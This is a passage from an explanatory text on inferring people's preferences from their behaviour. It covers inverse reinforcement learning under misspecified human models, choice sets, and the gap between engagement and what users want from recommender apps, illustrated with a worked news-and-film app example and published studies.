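Observing another person can shrink the set of rewards that fit the behaviour but never enlarge it. Suppose two viewers share the same tastes and choose optimally, but one always watches films and the other always reads the news. The first viewer's choices imply that films are at least as good as anything else, and the second's imply the same about news. Films and news must therefore be equally good, and at least as good as documentaries. A reward that is equal for all three still fits, as constant rewards always do.

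The example depends on the assumption that the two viewers share the same tastes. Without it, most people would conclude that one prefers films and the other prefers news. The result also depends on the limits the analyst declares. If one is too low, the constraint may exclude the true reward, and if all of them are generous, the set of possible rewards stays large. A log of behaviour doesn't contain these limits or any evidence that its users want the same things.

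For a single soft-optimal person, an analyst can report the set without either of these inputs, because Cao and colleagues' formula already describes it. In the two-page example, the prediction for the redesigned app depends only on v(A) − v(B), which could be any number, so the predicted share of switching could be anything between 0 and 100 per cent. If the analyst assumes that no two of her rewards differ by more than 1.9, then v(A) − v(B) lies between −1 and 1, and the prediction lies between 29 and 71 per cent. The range is wide, but a reader can see which assumption produced it and judge whether 1.9 is reasonable.

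## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong

Every method of inferring a person's cost function relies on a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. Some errors are harmless, but others reverse the inferred preference. An analyst who checks only how well the model predicts behaviour may never notice the reversal.

### A bias that looks like a preference

For the woman with the news and film app, a film costs 1 in the evening and 6 the next morning, and the news costs 3 in the evening and 2 the next morning. Suppose she discounts future costs hyperbolically instead of by a constant factor γ. In *hyperbolic discounting*, which psychologists use to explain procrastination and temptation, a person divides a cost d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Let a step be half a day and k be 1.5.

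At breakfast, the evening is one step away and the following morning two. The film comes to 1/2.5 + 6/4 = 1.9 and the news to 3/2.5 + 2/4 = 1.7, so she plans to read the news and go to bed. At ten in the evening, the film comes to 1 + 6/2.5 = 3.4 and the news to 3 + 2/2.5 = 3.8, so she starts the film. A constant discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because moving one step closer to the evening divides both totals by γ.

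Suppose she chooses soft-optimally at ten, with λ = 1 and a uniform baseline. The difference of 0.4 means she watches films on 60 per cent of evenings. An analyst who fits the usual maximum-entropy model without discounting concludes that a film's cost to her is 0.4 lower than that of the news, though her true undiscounted cost is 2 higher for the film. The model reproduces the frequency of her choices exactly, and a longer log would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

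*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds such biases into the model and infers them together with the preferences. Its simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and eats doughnuts instead. She is *naive*, meaning she expects to value things at the shop door as she did when she set out. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, meaning she foresees that she would give in, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

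Someone who plans consistently would have no reason to take either route. If Alice had wanted a doughnut, another branch was closer, and if she had wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The method considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors, and gives more weight to those who would probably have taken the observed route.

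In one test, a person chose doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Fifty volunteers saw the same three episodes, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split. With one answer per volunteer, the margin should be about 14 points. The result suggests that people do not simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, but it is weak evidence that they attribute the doughnut choices to temptation.

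Adding biases to the model also lets it explain the same behaviour in more ways. When the volunteers did not know what the walkers believed, they more often explained the routes by false beliefs or by preferences alone than by temptation. For example, Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The method ranked the explanations similarly, because inconsistent discounting produces these routes only for a narrow range of preferences.

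Beth's detour is useful evidence because taking a longer route makes sense only if she expects to be tempted. The app's log might contain similar evidence if the woman sets a time limit or turns off autoplay. But if she leaves her phone in the kitchen instead, the log will record only that she didn't open the app.

### One behaviour, opposite preferences

Evans and colleagues chose which biases to include. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could infer without making any such choice. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, mistakes and biases. The analyst sees only the policy p(R) and wants to recover both R and p.

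To make the problem as easy as possible, let the analyst know exactly what the woman would do in every situation. At least three simple descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She gets exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does the worst thing at every step |
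| Follows her policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

The third kind of planner also works with any other reward, so her behaviour alone does not restrict what her reward could be. The KL model has the same problem when the baseline is unknown, because for any reward there is some baseline that makes it fit her behaviour. Observing her in new environments does not help, because the policy already covers every situation and there is no limit on how the planner can map rewards to behaviour.

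Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and others to show that, whatever a machine does on her behalf, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour. Suppose a film is worth 1 to her and the news −1, or the reverse. A service that always plays films could lose 2 compared with the best choice. Choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average loss of 1, and no strategy guarantees less.

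### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. They show that the three descriptions in the table are nearly as short as any that fit. Running a program for any planner and reward that fit gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the three. If the original program takes a million bits, the extra lines might take a few hundred.

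The same is true of reversing the woman's preferences. We can replace R with −R, and the planner with one that negates its reward before applying the old planner. The two minus signs cancel, so the policy stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

A control engineer might describe the woman by a table of numbers and a rule that picks the lowest. She is rational if the numbers are costs, but if they are rewards, she always chooses what she likes least. The program is identical in both cases, so we cannot use any measure of its length to choose between the two readings.

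Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable description is much more complex than the three in the table, so a preference for simplicity would reject it. That description would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and centuries of work have produced no simple rule for deciding.

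These arguments show that the reasonable description is complex, but not that it is longer than the three degenerate ones. The shortest program for the woman's behaviour might be one that simulates her actual planning and wants, and the degenerate descriptions would then be slightly longer because they would be built from that program. Even a small difference in length can matter. A simplicity prior typically halves a description's probability for each extra bit, so a 20-bit advantage gives odds of about a million to one. The conjecture is therefore open. But even if simplicity did favour the true program, someone would still have to decide whether its numbers stand for what she likes or what she dislikes.

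### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

No one seriously thinks that the woman always does what she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that rule this out *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

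Absurd planners are easy to rule out, but two sensible models of a person can fit the same behaviour. In the hyperbolic discounting example, an analyst who trusts the woman's plans at breakfast concludes that she prefers the news and gives in to temptation at night. Another, who trusts her choices at ten in the evening, concludes that she prefers films and makes unrealistic plans. I called the film 2 worse by her own costs, but that number came from the example's description of her and is not in her log.

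Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can help distinguish between rewards that would explain the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting very confidently. Her hand loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he will win. Her reward in one case is the negative of her reward in the other.

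If we could see that she was calculating probabilities from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would need to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would again have to make assumptions about her rationality to interpret her choice. For the woman with the app, a company might use her search terms or how long she hesitates, but these have similar limits.

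The problem gets worse if the machine can change the person. A service might push her towards whatever is easiest to supply, then treat her new behaviour as evidence that she likes it. She may now have different tastes and be satisfying them rationally, or her tastes may be the same and the service has overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a machine that gives the first explanation a low probability can expect to gain by pushing her, if the new tastes are easy enough to satisfy.

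### Which errors are harmless

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. A more practical question is how wrong a standard model can be before the recovered reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate answered it for three common models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), assuming unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the recovered reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

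The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either standard, because it assumes that everything the person does is optimal. Even a single habitual mistake becomes part of the inferred reward.

The *Boltzmann-rational* model, a form of soft-optimal choice in which the person values each action as if optimal behaviour will follow it, does better. The reward it recovers has the correct optimal policies as long as the real person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. If the woman picks her favourite, a thriller, on 70 per cent of evenings and otherwise tends to pick whatever is higher on the screen, the analyst will mistake the order of the screen for a preference between comedies and documentaries, but will still correctly infer that she likes thrillers best. The condition fails if temptation makes her watch films on 60 per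 cent of evenings when the news would be better for her.

Under the stronger standard, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong value for the parameter that sets how strongly the person favours better actions. The same is true of the causal-entropy model, where that parameter is the weight on entropy. A wrong weight multiplies every reward by the same number, so it does not change their order. Under the weaker standard, the causal-entropy model has no condition as simple as the Boltzmann model's, because a person who values entropy may often choose an inferior action that keeps more options open.

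None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although they had supposed in 2023 that it would give one.

The explanation uses potential shaping, which moves rewards between moments without changing behaviour. If a person discounts at 0.9, raising the reward for starting a film by 90 and lowering the reward of the following morning by 100 leaves their behaviour unchanged, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. But an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 would value the film at 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1 more under the second reward than under the first. If the analyst ranked the news above the film by less than 1 under the first reward, the film ranks higher under the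 second, and the analyst cannot tell from the log which reward is right.

Wrong dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose an unknown film is good half the time. One viewer gets 2 from a good film and 0 from a bad one, and another gets the reverse, so the film is worth 1 on average to both. If the news is also worth 1 to both, they behave identically. An analyst who thinks 60 per cent of films are good would value the film at 1.2 for the first viewer and 0.8 for the second, so the analyst cannot tell from their behaviour whether the film is better or worse than the news.

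Skalse and Abate measure how bad such errors can be with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can leave the recovered reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The discount-factor result excludes only environments in which actions don't affect what happens next.

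These are worst cases, and one bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. In the discount-factor example, it took a shift of 100 to disturb a difference of 1. If no such shift could exceed 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor would change the comparison by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards can remove the bad pairs, but the analyst then needs some reason to think that the true reward satisfies the restriction. They also note that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary a good deal, so errors in practice may be much larger than 0.01.

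Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, including those that come from a finite log. It covers every model in which small changes in the reward produce small changes in behaviour. Suppose a soft-optimal viewer with λ = 1 likes films 0.02 more than the news. She will watch films on 50.5 per cent of evenings, and someone with the opposite preference will watch them on 49.5 per cent. Telling them apart reliably would take tens of thousands of evenings. Confusing the two is the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's distance, because the two viewers have opposite rankings, but giving this viewer the wrong item lowers her reward by only 0.02.

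The theorem still holds if we consider only rewards above a certain size, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which doesn't affect what she does. To exclude such cases, an analyst would have to assume a minimum size for the part of the reward that does affect her choices.

### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that small, deliberately chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But their conclusion was more hopeful, because they gave conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

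The main condition is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction away from the best-fitting reward. A slightly wrong model of the person tilts this curve a little, but if the peak is sharply curved, the tilt does not move the best-fitting reward far.

Whether the condition is reasonable depends on how often the person chooses each option. In a soft-optimal choice between films and news, with a uniform baseline and λ = 1, the inferred cost difference is the logarithm of the odds. If the woman watches films on 60 per cent of evenings and a model error makes this look like 61 per cent, the estimate changes by only 0.04. If the error makes 98 per cent look like 99, the estimate changes by 0.70, because the curvature is much lower when she so rarely chooses the news.

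There is no curvature in the directions that correspond to potential shaping, so the analyst must first remove that ambiguity, for example by fixing the rewards of some actions. Skalse and Abate object that the best-fitting reward is usually not unique, and that Hong and colleagues do not show whether strong log-concavity typically holds. They also criticise measuring error by the Euclidean distance between rewards. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are very close by that measure, while doubling a large reward moves it a long way without changing any ranking.

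The two sets of results are compatible. If the analyst has fixed the shaping and the subject varies her choices, a slightly wrong model will probably do little harm. But a bound proportional to the model's error is useful only when that error is small. With hyperbolic discounting, the analyst's model is wrong about how the subject weighs every morning against every evening, and the recovered difference has the wrong sign even though none of the theorems' bad cases applies.

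### Options the person never saw

A model of choice must also specify which options the person had. Suppose that on nine evenings out of ten the app shows the woman only films. On the other evenings it shows a film and a documentary, and she picks each half the time. Documentaries make up 5 per cent of her recorded choices. An analyst who assumes that both were always on offer infers, with λ = 1, that the cost of a documentary to her is log 19, or 2.94, higher than that of a film, when the two costs are actually equal.

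The mistake can reinforce itself. If the company responds by showing documentaries half as often, their share falls to 2.5 per cent and the inferred difference rises to 3.66. She seems to be losing interest in documentaries, although her tastes haven't changed.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, classified the mistakes a robot can make about which options a person had. They found that some make no difference on average, while others lead the robot to infer the opposite of the truth. For instance, a viewer who dislikes horror might see only two horror films on the screen and choose the milder one. An analyst who thinks the whole catalogue was available would infer that the viewer prefers horror to comedy.

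Leaving out a real option is just as misleading. A log that records only what the woman opens in the app shows her choosing between films and news, but omits the evenings when she preferred to see a friend. A cost function fitted to this log may describe which item she picks once she opens the app, but it cannot show whether she is glad to be using it.

The rankings in the experiments by Wang and colleagues have the same weakness. Most Yelp reviewers cannot have considered more than a small fraction of the businesses in the data, and they have not rejected the ones they have never heard of. The rankings still have some use, since people are unlikely to review a business they are unlikely to hear about. But the fitted cost combines what people know about with what they like. The difference matters for a recommender, whose main purpose is to tell people about things they don't know.

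A company can fix part of this problem fairly easily by recording what was on the screen. It is harder to know what the person noticed. If the documentary was at the bottom and she never looked there, a company relying on the screen record would still count it as refused.

### Learning the model of the person

If any model an analyst writes down is likely to be wrong, the analyst might try to learn one from data instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a reward and predicts how a person with that reward would behave, including any systematic mistakes.

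Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that such a network needs some starting point. One option is to train it first on tasks where the analyst already knows the reward, so that it learns how this person turns rewards into behaviour. The analyst can then use it to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. The other option is to assume that the person is close to noisily rational, train the network to plan that way, and then adjust it to the observed behaviour while fitting the reward.

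Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, a neural network only approximates an exact planner, and this approximation lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained. They concluded that a method should combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

The first starting point requires tasks where the woman's reward is known, and assumes she makes the same mistakes in them as when she uses the app at ten in the evening. A company could pay her to find a particular article quickly, but that would reveal little about how she resists a film. The second starting point works best if her biases are mild. Someone who regularly does the opposite of what she planned may be too far from rational for the network to learn the right explanation.

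### What a laboratory adds

Researchers who study movement have had more success because they can measure or control much of what an analyst of online behaviour must assume. Their methods also address the confusion between skill and desire in the steering experiment by Inga and colleagues.

A one-step version shows how an analyst can separate the two. A target appears at a random distance x from a person's hand, with mean 0 and variance 1. The person sees x with some visual noise of variance s², then moves by u, and minimises the expected value of

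q(x − u)² + u²,

where q is the weight on error relative to effort. The best estimate of x is the observed distance multiplied by 1/(1 + s²), since a sensible person trusts a blurred view less. The best movement is that estimate multiplied by q/(1 + q). On average, the hand therefore covers a share of the distance equal to

1/(1 + s²) × q/(1 + q).

Suppose people cover 40 per cent of the distance on average. They might have good vision (s² = 0.25) and little concern for accuracy (q = 1), which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or poor vision (s² = 1) and a strong concern for accuracy (q = 4), which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An analyst cannot tell which from the average movement alone, and one who ignored visual noise would infer a q of 0.67, which is wrong in both cases.

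The spread of the movements does distinguish the two people. For a target at a fixed distance, visual noise makes the hand's movements vary with a standard deviation of 0.4s, which is 0.2 for the first person and 0.4 for the second. Real muscles also add noise, so the analyst has to estimate this noise too, but a long series of movements provides enough information to do so if the model is right.

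*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applies this idea to people following a moving target on a screen. Earlier analyses of such tasks attributed all the inaccuracy to vision, which made people's eyesight look worse than in conventional tests. Straub and Rothkopf's model also includes variability in movement, the cost of effort and people's beliefs about how the target moves. In simulations and on previously published data, it recovered the perceptual thresholds and also estimated these other quantities. The conventional tests provide a check on the model because they measure vision independently of it.

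Straub, Schultheis and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to nonlinear systems in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty and behavioral costs*. They tested it on two classic control problems and two tasks modelled on human behaviour. In some such tasks, a person moves partly to see better, so a detour might reflect either uncertainty or a preference for the longer route. The method could distinguish these explanations. However, recovering known parameters from simulated people shows only that the estimator works when people behave as the model assumes.

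The laboratory makes this possible. The experimenter programs the target, so the dynamics are known, and can blur it to check that the estimate of visual noise changes while the estimate of effort does not. The participant has only a few possible movements and repeats the task many times. Above all, the experimenter tells the participant what to do, which settles the general form and sign of the cost in advance and leaves only a few weights unknown, such as the one on effort.

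The app's log has none of these advantages. The company could gain some of them by randomizing what the screen shows, which would at least establish what the woman could have chosen. It could also ask her at breakfast what she expects to watch that evening and how she expects to feel the next day. But it cannot give her a goal for the evening without changing what it is trying to learn.

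## The gap between what people choose and what they want

Even if an analyst avoids all these problems and recovers the exact cost function that generates the choices of the woman with the news and film app, that function may still assign a low cost to evenings she wishes she had spent differently. The experiments in the 2018 paper tested only prediction, so they could not detect this.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves them will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an online platform can make the same mistake even if it wants only to make its users happy, so advertising revenue does not fully explain why people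 regret the time they spend online.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two selves share control of one person. Suppose the woman is watching a stream of short clips. To her reflective self, a clip is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each clip, the reflective self has had enough with probability 1 − q, and from then on clips are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self reacts only to the clip it has just seen. The clip appeals to it with probability p, in which case she goes on to the next one automatically. The reflective self can close the app only when the clip does not appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.

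The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) clips on average and gains v − W from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) clips on average before she manages to leave, and each of these costs her W. This gives

average clips per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective self foresees all this, and if the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

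Let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.75, so she wants four clips and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes the clips increasingly moreish and changes nothing else. The last column gives the appeal of one more clip that an analyst would infer from a simple soft-optimal model with λ = 1 and a uniform baseline. This is the logarithm of the number of times she continues divided by the number of times she stops.

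| Moreishness p | Clips per visit | Benefit to her | Inferred appeal of one more clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 1.39 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 5 | 1.79 |
| 0.89 | 12 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | none, she stays away | 0 | |

The inferred appeal of the clips rises steadily while her benefit from them falls to zero. A company that relied on that estimate would think the clips were improving until she suddenly quit.

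A longer log would not solve the problem. Suppose that q is 0.5 and p is 0.75, so that on average she wants two clips and watches three more on impulse. Visit lengths then have the same distribution as with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5, including the same average of five clips, because swapping p and q only swaps the lengths of the two phases. But her benefit is 7 when she wants four of the five clips and 1 when she wants two.

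A longer visit can leave her better off. If more moreish clips are also better, with v = 3 + p, her benefit rises from 8 at p = 0 to 9 at p = 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.92, when a visit lasts nearly 16 clips. Visit length can mislead even when there is no impulse. Ten instructional clips worth 1.2 each give her a benefit of 2, while two clips worth 3 each give her 4.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. They also assume that the reflective self knows what a visit will be worth on average. Nobody in the model keeps using an app that does them more harm than good, so the model cannot represent someone who regrets most visits and comes back anyway.

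### What return visits reveal

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that people rarely either use a platform or quit it outright, and model how often they return. They expect a visit that did someone good to keep bringing that person back for a long time, and the pull of a merely moreish visit to fade quickly. Their model is a Hawkes process in which each past visit raises the rate of new visits in two ways:

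h(t) = μ + Σ [ aᵢ b e^(−b(t − tᵢ)) + uᵢ k e^(−k(t − tᵢ)) ].

Here aᵢ is the moreishness of the visit at time tᵢ, and uᵢ is its utility. Their effects fade at rates b and k, with b larger than k.

Let b = 4 and k = 1, the values in most of their simulations, and measure time in days. Suppose an evening of clickbait has a = 0.4 and u = 0.1, and a useful evening has a = 0.1 and u = 0.4. Immediately afterwards, the clickbait raises the woman's rate by 1.7 visits a day and the useful evening raises it by 0.8. A day later the increases are 0.07 and 0.15. Each evening directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so the two differ in the timing of the visits they trigger, not the average number.

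Agarwal and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood recovers both parts from unlimited data if the two effects fade at different rates. They assume that a description of every item is available, that a and u are linear in those descriptions, and that the visits cover enough different content. They also assume that what the app shows does not depend on when the person visited before, which they call crucial. Most recommenders violate this last assumption because they use past visits to choose content. The proof also has a gap, because it treats the content of a visit as a function of the time since the visit, while in the model it depends on when the visit took place.

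Even a complete proof would separate only a fast effect from a slow one, and calling them "moreishness" and "utility" assumes that utility is the slow one. A habit of checking the app at breakfast could last for months without doing the woman any good, whereas a video that shows her how to fix her boiler gives her no reason to return. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also ties the rate of return to the utility of past content, but adds a level of interest that falls with extended use. In that model, someone who stays away for a week may have liked the content but had enough of it for now.

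The only test used visits simulated from the model itself. When the effects of moreishness and utility faded at the same rate, the estimates of both were very poor, but they improved sharply as the rates moved apart. Recommending items by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending them by moreishness and utility combined, as a stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much, even when the two conflicted mildly. But the experiment on fading rates used more than a million visits by a single user, which would take about 280 years at ten visits a day. A platform could pool data from similar users, but it would first have to identify them.

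Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the model on a real platform. They expect it to be a better guide than engagement, because other studies have found that people tend to stay with services that are useful to them. They also warn against simply maximising the number of visits, since enough moreish content can also increase visits.

### Ranking by engagement and by stated preference

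Asking people is a more direct way to find out whether they want what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). At the time, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

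The 806 participants, all adults in the United States, installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, usually unable to tell which list a tweet came from. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

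The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their opponents. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the algorithm amplified emotional and toxic tweets.

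Participants wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, but they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection over all tweets, by 0.06. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences", which fits the political tweets better than the rest. Experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. An analyst who inferred preferences from time spent would therefore be right that people prefer the algorithm's selection overall, but wrong about political tweets, where mistakes probably do more damage.

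Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of about twenty collected. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's list. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and the list also had fewer tweets from political opponents. People may sincerely want a feed in which only their opponents are attacked, and a platform that followed their stated preferences would provide it.

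This was an exploratory analysis of a small pool of tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Nobody used the third list, so the study cannot show whether it would have left anyone better off. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey.

In a later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. They labelled the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold, and attribute the mismatch between the feeds and those values to conflicts in what people engage with.

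### The case for trusting choices

Economists who rely on revealed preference trust choices more than statements. Two of the reasons, according to Milli and colleagues, are that statements may not predict behaviour and that people may adjust their answers to the situation in which they are asked. The woman with the app gives up nothing by telling a researcher that she would rather read the news, but she has to give up a film to read it at ten in the evening.

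She also knows things about her life that no analyst does. The late film may be her only time to herself, and she may think it worth a tired morning. By breakfast the film is over and she feels only the tiredness, so her regret then is not obviously a better guide to what she wants than her choice the night before.

Critics call it paternalistic to overrule her choices, because whoever does so has to decide which of her preferences is right, the one she acts on or the one she holds on reflection. A company that claims to know what she really wants may also conclude that she wants whatever suits the company. Even a well-meaning intervention can leave her worse off by her own reflective standard. In the example where moreish clips are also better, removing all the moreishness would lower her benefit from 9 to 8.

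These are good arguments against replacing her choices with somebody else's idea of a good evening, but they are weaker when her own choices conflict. If she sets a time limit at breakfast and overrides it at night, she has made two choices, and revealed preference gives us no basis for deciding which one to respect. The company also cannot avoid the problem by leaving everything to her, because it has to put something at the top of the screen, and that affects what she opens.

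A less paternalistic option is to let the user choose whether the app ranks items by what she opens or by what she says she wants. She would probably make that choice in a reflective mood, so it would still favour her reflective self. But she could reverse it whenever she liked, and the company would not have to decide which self is the real one.

### When the platform changes what people like

Trusting choices is harder to defend if the platform helped to produce the preferences behind them. Suppose the woman starts out indifferent between films and news. The company promotes films for a month because it has just bought a large catalogue, and she watches them on 70 per cent of evenings. She gets to know the actors and becomes attached to a series, and by the end of the month her cost for a film is 0.4 lower than for the news. After the promotion stops, she still watches films on 60 per cent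 of evenings. An analyst with λ = 1 and a uniform baseline correctly infers the difference of 0.4.

If the company had promoted the news instead, the analyst might have found a difference of 0.4 in the other direction, and that would also have been correct. The estimate is right, unlike in the earlier example of the rarely shown documentaries, but the company helped shape the costs being estimated. If it then cites her love of films as its reason for promoting more of them, it is relying on a preference it helped create.

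Armstrong and Mindermann's result about machines that gain by changing people's tastes applies here, even if nobody at the company intends to change hers. An algorithm that learns by trial and error to increase her use over several months will change her tastes if that happens to work.

It is not clear how much platforms change people in practice. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that the ranking algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm partly shaped even the chronological list in their audit. This makes a chronological feed an imperfect baseline P for what people would see without any optimisation, since years of optimisation have influenced whom they follow. However, Milli and colleagues also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which different ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of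 up to three months.

A company could measure part of its influence by promoting films to a random half of its users for a month and then showing everyone the same screen. If the first half kept watching more films than the other half, the promotion must have changed them, though perhaps in their habits rather than their tastes. The experiment would not show whether the change was bad. People often come to love things that someone else showed them, and a viewer who discovers documentaries this way may be glad of it for years.

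### Asking as well as watching

Some questions provide information that observation cannot. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answers with the time they spend. In the example with five clips per visit, the log could not show whether the woman wanted four clips or two. If she says four, p is 0.5 and her benefit is 7, and if she says two, p is 0.75 and her benefit is 1. The company has to ask only enough people to learn what kind of content it has, and can then use that knowledge to interpret the much larger log. However, it should not aim only to minimise unwanted use, because unwanted use would also be zero if people never opened the app.

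Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, combine questions with demonstrations in a similar way. A person teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright every time but carry it past a laptop at varying distances. Either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were concentrating on the cup. In the model, the demonstrations depend only on the product of a feature's importance and the attention the person pays to it. For the laptop, an importance of 2 with attention of 0.1 gives the same product, 0.2, as an importance of 0.2 with attention of 1. Asking for new demonstrations with the laptop in mind should raise the attention to about 1 in both cases, making the products about 2 and 0.2.

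A robot can look for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after this explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first did hardly any better. The effects were small, and the researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature.

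A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot shows two movements that differ mainly in the uncertain feature and asks which the person prefers. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the other features and discards its misleading estimate for the uncertain one. In simulations, this improved the results by 13 per cent over a standard method after five questions. In a study with another twelve people, the better-chosen questions and an explanation of what to look for each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Answering questions was physically much easier than guiding the arm by hand, but there was no clear evidence that it took less mental effort.

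In simulations with a single uncertain feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results declined as the questions continued, because answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. The app could have the same problem. If the company asks the woman whether she would like more sleep, she will probably say yes, as nearly everyone would. It would learn more by asking whether she prefers a film and bed at midnight or the news and bed at half past ten, because either choice means giving something up.

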